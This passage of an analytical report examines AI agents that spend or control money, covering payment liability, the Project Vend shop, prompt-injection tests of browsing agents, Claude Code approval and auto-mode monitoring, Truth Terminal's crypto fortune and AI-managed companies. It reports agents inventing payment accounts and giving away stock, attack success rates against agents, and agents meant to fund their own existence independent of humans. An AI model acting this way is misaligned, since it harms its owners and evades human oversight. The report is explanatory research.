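| US company payment | Company, unless the bank ignored its instructions | Company |
| UK bank transfer | Unsettled | Bank, if regulators extend refunds to agents |

### How often agents make bad payments

In Project Vend, the best-known test of an agent running a business, the AI developer Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, in 2025, the agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff.

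The agent lost money. Anthropic reports that it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave away stock and told customers to send money to a payment account it had invented. It failed to take an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

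Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of its AI-run shop, with newer models, better records of costs and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes, but it made several changes at once and had no comparison shop, so the result does not show how much each one helped.

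The second phase also tested whether another agent could approve financial decisions. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI manager built on the same model. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which give up all the revenue from a sale. These results make COSO's advice to compare independent models look sensible.

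Anthropic did not give the shopkeeper a way to make payments, so a person had to approve its purchases. Many of its losses came from discounts, low prices and free items, which a check on outgoing payments would miss. A business that lets an agent set prices would need limits on those too.

Project Vend was a single shop with unusually mischievous customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a controlled simulation built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

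A purchase had value to the customer only if it included everything she had asked for. The best models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and 65% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.

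All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better ones. A person who sees only the final basket would rarely catch this mistake, because the price looks reasonable and the basket doesn't show the better offer. She would need to see the alternatives, which takes longer than 30 seconds.

In the simulation, a wrong order can also lose the customer more than its price. Bansal and colleagues valued a correct order at twice the average price of its items. Blocking a wrong $40 order saves the customer $40, and if she then gets the right order for $40, she gains another $40 because it is worth $80 to her. A check that corrects mistakes therefore breaks even at half the payment size of one that only stops them. The simulation used models from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

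### Attacks on agents that can spend

Attackers can also cause agents to make bad payments, as in the APort Vault tests. Anthropic commissioned a broader test from Trajectory Labs, covering agents that browse the web and use other software. Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times, including scenarios of financial fraud and credential theft.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models when an automatic check reviewed the models' actions. Without that check, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 6% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic review.

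Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for the test. OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time the results appeared, and Trajectory Labs did not test the extra safeguards in either company's own browser software. A true failure rate of up to about 4% could still produce a perfect score across 72 independent scenarios.

The p in the break-even formula is the chance that a payment is bad, so an attack success rate has to be multiplied by the share of payments that face an attack. If one purchase in 200 faced an attack and 6% of the attacks worked, about one purchase in 3,300 would be bad. If those were the only bad payments, a 20-cent check that caught 80% of them would be worthwhile only for purchases above about $830. Agents that buy from unfamiliar sellers will face more attacks, so a check is more valuable for them than for an agent that reorders groceries from one shop.

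None of these tests measures how many ordinary payments go wrong. Card issuers and agent platforms could estimate that number from refunds and disputes, though they would miss bad purchases that customers never report.

### How well people check

The examples so far assume that a person catches 80% of bad payments. That may be far too high, judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running many commands, and they approved 97% of these requests.

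That figure alone does not prove they stopped reading. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect checker would still approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if approved.

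The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People got worse over a session, catching about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

| People's catch rate in Anthropic's study | Break-even payment for someone who bears the whole loss | Break-even payment for someone who bears a tenth |
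|---|---|---|
| 17%, early in a session | $118 | $1,176 |
| 13.6%, on average | $147 | $1,471 |
| 5%, after 50 or more requests | $400 | $4,000 |

The table assumes that each check still takes 30 seconds. A reflexive tap might take two seconds, which would cost 1.3 cents and lower the break-even payment at a 5% catch rate to $27. A tap prevents far less loss than a careful check, even though their break-even payments are similar. On a $200 payment, a tap saves a net 9 cents or so, compared with $1.40 for a careful check that catches 80%.

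Adding a person to a good automatic check may achieve very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the same rates held for payments, a shopper whose agent already had such a check should spend 30 seconds reviewing a payment only if it was above about $3,500.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it can work longer without stopping. Its description of the study also leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Without that number, a high catch rate could just mean that auto mode blocks too much, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. But a model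 graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### Why users switch approval off

Many users were already letting the agent act without approval before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

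Users seem to delegate more as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites earlier Anthropic research which found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users could have learned that the agent was reliable or become bored with checking it, or the cautious ones could have stopped using it.

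In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can choose manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic and many of its users therefore both pushed toward less manual approval, without any change in the law.

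### Why coding may differ from spending

A payment request is usually easier to understand than a computer command. Most people can judge whether $900 is too much for shoes, whereas a dangerous command may look like dozens of safe ones. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A shopper who would bear the loss has more reason to read the request.

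How often an agent asks for approval also matters. A programmer may see hundreds of requests in a day, while a household agent might ask about five purchases a week. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected plans because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they were evidently reading them. This supports showing a shopper the plan for a whole holiday instead of asking about each booking.

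Some problems with human approval do carry over to payments. People tend to accept what an automated system suggests without looking for contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Even with money at stake, the London trader at Citigroup dismissed 711 warnings, and three people approved the mistaken Revlon payment. A fake shop can have a plausible name and a normal price, so a shopper may read the whole request and still approve it.

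Refund rules probably also make shoppers less careful. The catch rate for payments is therefore likely to fall as the checker bears less of the loss, so the formula's d and s would fall together. A study like Anthropic's, with real purchases and different refund terms, could measure this.

### Insurance and vendor guarantees

A company could buy insurance against its agent's mistakes instead of checking each payment. Insurance makes sense for rare, large losses, but it can give the company less reason to check. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a month of $200 each, one in a hundred is bad, and checking each payment costs 20 cents and catches 80% of the bad ones.

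| Monthly amounts | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses | $2,000 | $400 |
| Company's share if insurance pays 90% | $200 | $40 |
| Insurer's share | $1,800 | $360 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $200 |

Without insurance, checking costs the company $200 a month and saves it $1,600. With insurance, checking saves the company only $160, so the company would stop checking. The insurer would then pay out $1,440 more each month, which gives it a strong reason to charge less for companies that check or to refuse claims from those that don't.

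Insurance could therefore keep agents' payments checked, though not necessarily by a person. An insurer wants the cheapest control that works. If automatic checks catch far more errors than tired employees do, it may require a payment cap, an allowlist and an outside program to check payments, and ask for human approval only for the largest ones. The insurer would need reliable data on losses, which will be hard to collect while developers keep replacing the models.

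A guarantee from the agent's developer could work better in one respect, because the developer can fix the fault that caused the loss. A platform that refunds bad purchases pays for losses caused by a badly chosen default or an unreliable model. But the trading platforms that Finder compared don't refund an agent's bad trades.

Large guarantees are also risky for the companies that offer them. Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. If a faulty update made 500,000 agents each waste $100 on the same day, their developer would owe $50 million under its guarantee. A small developer could go bankrupt and leave its customers unpaid. Ordinary insurance works best when customers' losses are mostly independent, but these losses would all have the same cause.

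### Where private interest sustains checking

Companies have the clearest reason to check their agents' large payments, because Article 4A usually makes them bear the loss and one bad payment can cost more than a year of checks. Bank limits and automatic checks are better than approval by a tired employee with a long queue. For payments below the break-even size, human approval costs more than it saves, so it is sensible to drop it.

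US debit card users also have the right incentive, but only if they know the rule. A shopper who wrongly believes that her bank will refund 90% of any loss will skip checks on purchases below $250, although she should check anything above $25. Banks and agent platforms could correct that belief with one sentence when she connects her account. Platforms have little commercial reason to include it, since the warning might deter her from connecting the account.

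Merchants who bear the cost of disputes have a reason to want a human to approve an agent's purchases, but they also want the sale. A large merchant can pass the loss to the platform, and a small one may accept the risk because customers will otherwise buy elsewhere. Merchants will probably keep approval for expensive, non-refundable goods but not for cheap ones.

Agent platforms have the least private incentive to check payments. They design the approval prompt, suggest the spending cap and often earn more when purchases go through, yet their liability to users is unsettled. Platforms and many of their users are pushing to remove approval, while customers, merchants and companies mostly bear the losses. The liability rules have not changed for agents, but evidence from Claude Code suggests that approval can become a formality for many users before a vendor turns it off by default.

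## Who owns what an AI agent controls

Shopping and trading agents spend money that belongs to a person or a company, so courts can usually identify somebody to bear a loss. Identifying somebody is harder when the assets seem to belong to the agent. Legal ownership may then be separate from control, which for digital tokens means holding the key that moves them.

### Truth Terminal's fortune

The best-known supposed AI owner is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts crude jokes and manifestos on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, released it there in June 2024, and a month later it caught the attention of Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) confirm in *Truth Terminal* that Andreessen granted the bot $50,000 in bitcoin.

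According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the bot gave Andreessen a bitcoin address it had made up, and any money he sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet, connected the bot to it and corrected the post. The bot's first expense was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

Most of the fortune came from GOAT, a memecoin (a joke-based token whose price depends mainly on attention). Walker (2025) reports in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that an anonymous account sent the bot a link to the new token on 10 October 2024. Ayrey asked the bot several times whether it endorsed GOAT, got a yes each time and approved the post. Speculators sent large amounts of GOAT and other tokens to both Ayrey and the bot, as they often do when they hope a public figure will promote a coin.

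GOAT's total market value was about $300 million by 22 October and more than $1 billion about a month later. By October 2025 it had settled at around $80 million, so $1,000 invested near the peak would have been worth about $80. Walker gives two figures for the highest value of the bot's own holdings, $50 million and $66 million. Both value the holdings at the market price, which selling that much would probably have pushed down.

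### Who held the keys

MDZ reports that Ayrey set up a second wallet for the GOAT and gave the bot no access to it. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes his statement that he managed the wallet, would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" and would leave the tokens alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions. The bot also could not post without him, though he told Walker that he tried to pick the answer closest to its intent. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again*, calls Ayrey "the agent's agent".

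By MDZ's own account, the bot could not spend its millions because Ayrey chose to keep the key, yet MDZ blames the law. A blockchain accepts any valid signature, whether from a person or a program, so Ayrey could have given the bot control in minutes.

His caution was sensible. In late October 2024, attackers used fake documents to take over his personal X account and promote their own memecoin, but they did not gain access to the wallets. A chatbot that talks to strangers all day and can sign transactions would have been an easier target.

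In early 2025 Ayrey set up the Truth Collective to hold the assets. CoinGape describes a legal structure that acts as the bot's proxy and a foundation for the wallets and intellectual property. A council of people Ayrey considers highly ethical advises the proxy. In October 2025 Walker wrote that the Truth Collective "will be" a non-profit that owns the wallets until AIs can own property themselves. An undated MDZ article calls it a foundation that administers the wallets. It is unclear from these accounts whether legal ownership has fully passed to the Truth Collective. Ayrey still says he wants the bot to "own itself".

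### Title and contracts under present law

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own anything. A court would probably treat Ayrey as the owner of the tokens until he transferred them, perhaps with duties arising from his public promises, even if the speculators who sent them believed they were giving them to a chatbot. If he had gone bankrupt before the transfer, his creditors could have tried to claim the tokens. A foundation solves that problem because it is a legal person separate from him, but the foundation then owns the tokens, and the people who run it can overrule the bot.

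Software can make binding contracts on someone else's behalf. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody read the terms. If a traveller's agent books a $400 room from a hotel's booking program while she is asleep, the contract is between her and the hotel, and she owes the $400.

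The word "agent" is slightly misleading. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the other side himself, but a program has nothing to pay with, so the law treats it as a tool of the person who uses it. How far this rule applies when an AI agent acts against instructions is unsettled, as it is in payment law, but contract law stopped requiring human review of ordinary purchases long before anyone sold AI agents.

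Owners can also give agents limited control. Zhang and colleagues describe token allowances, in which the owner keeps the tokens and lets the agent's address move up to a set number of them. In Wang's design, the owner's master key generates each agent's key, and the owner can freeze any agent at any time. Wang wants agents to be "economically capable but never economically sovereign", but accepts that the protection fails if an agent can reach the signing software by another route.

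### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles from 2014 onwards that US law may already allow an AI system to run a legal person, even if the system cannot be one itself. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, set most of its internal rules by contract.

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
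2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to act as a particular algorithm decides.
3. She transfers assets to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves a company with property, a bank account and no members.

The algorithm still owns nothing, but the company is a legal person that can own property and sue, and it has no human owner with a right to interfere.

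The difficulty is that many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern answers that this is a default rule in the uniform act, a model for many states' laws, and the founder can exclude it in the operating agreement. He has also suggested using two companies, each the sole member of the other, so that neither is ever without a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, rejects this reading. Legislatures wrote these statutes for companies that people own, and he doubts that courts would let a gap in the drafting create something close to AI personhood. An operating agreement is also a contract among members, and it is unclear who would be bound by it or could enforce it after the last member leaves. Lynn LoPucki, a professor of business law, thinks the method could work but objects to it because he worries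 that criminals would use such companies and that states competing for company registrations would have little reason to stop them.

Courts seem more likely to adopt Scherer's reading, since judges rarely welcome results the legislature never considered. But the dispute has limited commercial importance, because a founder who wants the profits has good reason not to withdraw. She can remain as the member, let the algorithm decide everything and collect the money, and nobody disputes that this is lawful.

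### Delaware's AI-managed company

Delaware's proposal is closer to that last arrangement than to Bayern's. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily business an AI agent would manage. The company could own and sell property, take on debts, and sue and be sued. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded.

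The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member had underfunded it or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 of capital causes $400,000 of losses. If $100,000 counts as adequate funding, $300,000 of the losses go uncompensated and the member owes the people harmed nothing. The capital requirement therefore determines how much of the agent's risk falls on outsiders.

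AICs would exist only within a 30-month trial, with participants chosen by a committee. They could not do banking. Each would have to keep a log and tell its customers and suppliers that it is an AIC. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and that the activity would move offshore, onto anonymous systems no court can reach. This is the fourth premise of the erosion argument, but they welcome the result. Neither is neutral. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee that admits companies, and her state earns a large part of its revenue from registering them. Still, their safeguards are stronger than any in Bayern's version, which would leave no member to fund the company or answer for fraud.

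### State laws against AI personhood

Other states have moved in the opposite direction.

| Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho statute | The state shall not grant personhood to AI, nor to animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment | Enacted 2022 |
| Utah statute | Government bodies may not grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, nor in land, water, plants or animals | Enacted 2024 |
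| Ohio House Bill 469 | AI could not be a legal person, own or hold title to property, or serve as a company's director, officer or manager | Introduced 2025; lapses if not passed by the end of 2026 |

Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to AI in the same laws that deny it to lakes and animals, which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of nature as about software. Both laws forbid something that no business was doing. An agent in Utah can still spend its owner's money, trade her shares or control her wallet, because it doesn't need to be a legal person to do so. The laws probably don't cover a company managed by AI either, because the company is the legal person.

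Ohio's bill would have more practical effect because it would bar AI from management posts. That would block the arrangement that Bayern and Delaware rely on, at least for companies formed in Ohio. As introduced, the bill would also bar AI from "controlling" property. A court that took that word literally could apply the ban to every trading agent in the state. A narrower reading is more plausible, because the bill also attributes assets managed by an AI system to the people or companies responsible for it, and so assumes that AI will keep managing assets.

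### Who would profit from AI ownership

Most businesses would gain nothing if their agents owned assets. A retailer wants its agent to buy stock cheaply, but if the agent owned the stock, the retailer would have paid for goods it didn't own. Brokers, card issuers and corporate treasuries wouldn't gain either, because they make money from agents with wide authority over somebody's assets.

The case for letting agents own assets comes mainly from people who want agents to be independent of humans. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) imagines agents that earn cryptocurrency and spend it on their own computing and electricity, so that they can keep running without anyone's financial help. Xu also cites the cost of supervising tiny payments, but a human owner can avoid that by giving the agent an allowance to spend without approval, while still owning the money. Agents therefore need to own assets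 only if independence is itself the goal.

Developer Sigil Wen claims to have built an AI that already pays for its own existence with an x402 wallet, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied that putting more distance between people and AI is bad for the world. He also pointed out that such agents run on models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is doubtful that they are sovereign. If the model provider closes the account, the agent stops working, however much money is in its wallet.

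Three groups do have a financial interest. Token promoters benefit from the story of an AI millionaire, as GOAT's rise suggests, whether or not the AI holds the key. People who deploy risky agents would like a separate entity to absorb the losses, and an AIC would partly do so. People trying to hide money from creditors or tax authorities would welcome assets with no identifiable owner. All three groups are smaller and less respectable than the market for shopping and trading agents, which probably explains why businesses have put up so little resistance to bans on AI personhood.

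### What title still decides

A ban on ownership could therefore remain in force and have little effect on how much agents do. But legal title matters a great deal once something goes wrong or an outsider has a claim on the assets. Suppose an agent alone holds the key to $2 million of a company's tokens.

| Event | Is the agent's control enough? | What title decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys or sells | Yes | Who gains or loses from the trade |
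| A thief takes the tokens | No | The company can sue to recover them; the agent cannot |
| The tokens rise in value and the agent sells | No | The company owes any tax on the gain |
| The company wants a bank loan | Rarely | The bank wants a borrower it can sue and collateral the borrower owns |
| A supplier wins a court judgment | No | The supplier can claim the company's assets |

Borrowing is the least certain of these. Some blockchain lending programs accept tokens from any wallet as collateral and sell them automatically if their price falls too far. An agent can borrow there without anyone checking who legally owns the tokens, but it has to lock up tokens worth more than the loan. Xu proposes that agents without assets pledge their reputation instead. However, a lender cannot sell a reputation, and an agent that can create a new identity for free has less to lose from ruining the old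 one.

Title is also worth less to the owner and its creditors if nobody can control the asset. A judge can order the company to pay its supplier and punish directors who refuse. But if no human has a copy of the key and the agent doesn't cooperate, the company cannot transfer the tokens. It might also owe tax on money it cannot reach. A rule requiring a person or company to keep a working copy of the key, or the power to freeze the wallet, would protect creditors better than a declaration that AI is not a person. Neither Idaho nor Utah has such a rule.

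The limit on AI ownership has held so far, largely because few businesses have had a reason to challenge it. Ayrey, some cryptocurrency developers, Norm Ai and the Delaware Secretary of State have challenged it or looked for a way around it. Late buyers of GOAT lost heavily in a market built on the idea of a rich chatbot. If Delaware's legislature adopts the AIC, it will create a way around the limit without changing any ban on AI personhood.

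## Two ownership limits that gave way under commercial pressure

Because bans on ownership by AI have cost businesses little so far, they are a weak test of whether ownership limits last. Two older American limits blocked much larger profits. One barred corporations from owning shares in other corporations. The other, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, kept commercial banks out of most securities business.

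### Why states limited corporations

In the early 19th century, US state legislatures usually passed a separate law to create each corporation. General laws later let founders create one by filing papers, but only within set limits. Brandeis (1933) described those limits in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, written in *Liggett v. Lee*, where the Supreme Court ruled for chain stores that had challenged a Florida tax.

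New York at first capped a corporation's capital at $100,000 in some businesses and $50,000 in others. The cap had risen to $2 million by 1880 and $5 million by 1889. States also restricted what a corporation could do and how much it could borrow, and often limited its life to 20, 30 or 50 years. According to Brandeis, legislators feared monopoly and the power of capital over labour. They also feared that a corporation with no end date would accumulate property forever.

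The caps on size would have meant little if corporations could own each other. With $5 million, a corporation could buy 51% of companies together worth almost $10 million and control all of them. Those companies could then do the same, and each layer would roughly double the property under one board's control. FindLaw's text of the dissent traces New York's ban on such shareholding to an 1848 statute. The ban had narrow exceptions, such as for shares taken as security for a debt.

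### The trust as a workaround

Manufacturers wanted to combine because competition could ruin them. A factory with high fixed costs loses less by selling cheaply than by standing idle, so prices collapsed when demand fell. *Taxing Conditions* (Jerneck, 2015), a sociological study of how corporate law changed, explains that firms first tried cartels. Courts would not enforce these agreements, so any member could cheat.

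A trust solved that problem. Shareholders of competing companies handed their shares to a small group of trustees and received certificates that paid part of the combined profits. The trustees voted all the shares, so one board could set prices and output for a whole industry. Because the trustees were individuals, the ban on corporations owning shares did not apply to them. Standard Oil adopted this arrangement in 1882.

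The workaround was open to legal challenge, because a company that let trustees run it might be exceeding its charter. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of a company that had joined the sugar trust. The next year the refiners regrouped as a single New Jersey corporation, which could lawfully own the shares.

### New Jersey's laws and the fees they earned

In 1888 New Jersey first gave corporations a general power to own shares in other corporations, and in 1893 it made that power unconditional. Its general law of 1896 combined this power with unlimited life and the right to enter almost any business. A company could incorporate in New Jersey and do all its business elsewhere.

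Legislators may not have understood what they were permitting in 1888. The state's Assembly passed two bills against cartels that year, which then died in a Senate committee, but almost none of its members voted against the shareholding bills. Jerneck argues that many members failed to see that a company could restrict competition by buying its rivals. The more consistent votes of members who were lawyers support this explanation. However, the Assembly had only 60 members, and some may have supported the cartel bills for show, expecting the Senate to block them.

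The laws brought in a lot of money. Under a tax New Jersey introduced in 1883, large companies paid 20 cents per $1,000 of capital when they incorporated. From 1886 New York charged $1.25 per $1,000. A company with $10 million of capital would pay $2,000 in New Jersey and $12,500 in New York. New Jersey also taxed its corporations every year.

| Year | Corporate taxes as % of New Jersey's state revenue |
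|---|---|
| 1887 | 11 |
| 1892 | 24 |
| 1896 | 32 |
| 1900 | 39 |
| 1904 | 48 |
| 1907 | 56 |
| 1908 | 25 |
| 1913 | 27 |

Jerneck, the source of these figures, also found that governors of both parties credited the permissive laws with the extra revenue. In the first seven months of 1899, 1,336 companies incorporated in New Jersey with over $2 billion of authorised capital. At the 1883 rate, their incorporation fees would have been about $400,000. Some owned no factories, and the Amalgamated Copper Company's only assets were shares in other corporations.

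### How other states followed

New York loosened its rules to stop companies leaving. It abolished its cap on capital in 1890 and let corporations own shares in a few more cases. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric. According to FindLaw, he explained that the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey. Later that year New York gave corporations a broader right to own shares, 44 years after enacting the ban.

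All seven of the largest trusts in 1904 were New Jersey corporations. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899, Massachusetts revised its own in 1903, and 22 states passed laws allowing corporations to hold shares between 1889 and 1915. Firms that sold incorporation services advertised the most permissive states. One pamphlet recommended Maine for its low fees and its lack of limits on capital or debt.

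Brandeis concluded that the leading states still thought the limits desirable but had decided it was futile to keep them. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. He was defending a state's right to tax large chains, so he had reason to stress the harm done by corporate size. But the New York governor's explanation and the dates of the laws support his account.

No regulator could waive the ban on shareholding, but a single state was enough to undermine it everywhere. New York could enforce its rule against its own corporations, but a New Jersey corporation could own New York businesses. Brandeis believed states could constitutionally exclude outside corporations from purely local business, but a state that did so would have risked losing jobs and investment as well as fees.

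### New Jersey's reversal in 1913

Bills to tighten New Jersey's law failed in 1897, 1898, 1906 and 1910. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson, about to become US president, persuaded the legislature to pass a package of laws nicknamed the Seven Sisters. They outlawed trusts and restricted holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies.

Jerneck thinks the state could afford the change because it had found another source of money. A 1906 law led to much higher taxes on railroad property, and by 1908 the share of revenue from corporate taxes had fallen from 56% to 25%. Jerneck also examined 20 attempts between 1846 and 1913 to change New Jersey's corporate law against the interests of its dominant businesses. Eight succeeded, but all five attempts made while the existing law supplied the state's largest source of revenue failed. A gap that wide would occur by chance about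 one time in 20, and the evidence is weaker than that suggests because some bills came up together. Grandy (1989), in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, instead links Delaware's rise to changes in New Jersey's economy.

The reversal's cost to New Jersey is hard to estimate. Corporate taxes still provided 27% of the state's revenue in 1913, but companies that stayed would have kept paying the annual tax. The state mostly lost future business, judging by where merging companies incorporated.

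| State of incorporation | 1895–1904 | 1905–1914 | 1915–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 79.1% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| New York | 3.7% | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Delaware | 2.6% | 8.3% | 38.2% |

The table, from data in Jerneck, gives each state's share of the capital in these mergers. The middle period spans the reform, so the table doesn't show how much business had already left by then. New Jersey had repealed most of the restrictions by 1920, but Delaware kept its lead. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* attributes such lasting leads to legal infrastructure as well as statutes. Experienced judges and lawyers are part of that infrastructure, and a rival state cannot create them by passing a law.

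Manufacturers pressed for the right to own other companies, and New Jersey welcomed them for the fees. States repealed the limit on such ownership after trusts had worked around it and New Jersey had made it easy to avoid. Customers paid more where mergers reduced competition, and many lived in states that received none of the fees. Brandeis also worried about political power, since by 1933 some 200 corporations outside banking controlled about a quarter of national wealth.

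Federal law replaced part of the protection. In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company that controlled competing railroads. Companies could still own other companies, but not to monopolise a market.

### Glass-Steagall and the word "principally"

About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many in Congress blamed the banks' securities business. They were especially worried about underwriting, in which a firm buys a company's new shares or bonds and sells them to investors. A bank that had lent $10 million to a failing railroad could underwrite $10 million of the railroad's bonds, sell them to its own depositors and have the railroad repay the loan with the proceeds. The depositors would bear the loss when the railroad failed.

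Glass-Steagall, the name for four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, prohibited banks from underwriting most company securities, though they could still deal in government bonds. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from having affiliates (companies under the same ownership) that were "engaged principally" in securities business the banks could not do themselves.

By the 1980s the largest banks were losing business because of this separation. Big companies that had once borrowed from banks were selling short-term debt directly to investors instead. Investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch arranged these sales and could do so freely because they weren't commercial banks. Many foreign banks could both lend and underwrite in their home countries. Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust asked the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to let their affiliates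 compete.

Congress had not defined "principally", so the Federal Reserve could loosen the limit without a new law. In 1987 its board voted three to two to let affiliates underwrite some of the restricted securities, as long as this business produced no more than 5% of an affiliate's revenue. Paul Volcker, the board's chairman, voted against the change. The investment banks' trade association sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the core of the decision in 1988. The Federal Reserve then raised the ceiling twice, much as UK regulators raised the contactless limit in steps.

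| Year of decision | Ceiling on restricted business | Restricted revenue allowed alongside $900 million of permitted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $47 million |
| 1989 | 10% | $100 million |
| 1996 | 25% | $300 million |

The percentage rose fivefold, but the restricted revenue allowed to an affiliate with $900 million of permitted revenue rose more than sixfold. A bank could raise the allowed amount further by moving its government bond trading into the affiliate, which added permitted revenue without reducing anything else. A limit set as a share of total activity therefore allows more of the restricted activity as the total grows. At 25%, banks could buy whole investment firms, as Bankers Trust did with Alex. Brown in 1997.

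### The merger that came before the repeal

In April 1998 Citicorp announced a merger with Travelers, which owned a large investment bank, Salomon Smith Barney, and a large insurance business. The investment bank could fit under the Federal Reserve's revenue ceiling, but the insurance business was a greater obstacle because the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 generally barred companies that owned banks from underwriting insurance.

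That act gave a new bank holding company two years to sell prohibited businesses, and the Federal Reserve could extend this by up to three more. Citicorp and Travelers used the grace period to merge before the law allowed them to stay combined. The Federal Reserve approved the merger in September 1998. Unless Congress changed the law before the grace period ended, one of the world's largest financial companies would have to sell much of its business.

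In November 1999, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed section 20 and a related ban on shared directors and officers, and allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to belong to the same group. The sections that restrict a bank's own underwriting remain in force, but a bank's sister company can now underwrite without a revenue ceiling.

The limit on affiliates lasted 66 years but weakened over the last 12, after the Federal Reserve's 1987 decision, although the statute did not change. The largest banks pushed to loosen the limit, while investment banks at first fought the change in court. The Federal Reserve interpreted the statute in a way that came close to creating an exemption, Citicorp and Travelers worked around what remained, and Congress then repealed the limit.

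People dispute who bore the losses because of the 2008 financial crisis. Citigroup, the company created by the merger, needed $45 billion of government capital, so taxpayers took on a large risk, though Citigroup later repaid the money. But Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, the investment banks whose collapses did most to spread panic, didn't belong to commercial banking groups, so repeal cannot easily explain their failures.

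### Inefficient rules or eroded ones

Both histories fit the erosion argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the limits had become wasteful. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that large corporations became common because they were more efficient, and that the law changed to accommodate them. A single company could plan production across many factories and spread its fixed costs over more goods.

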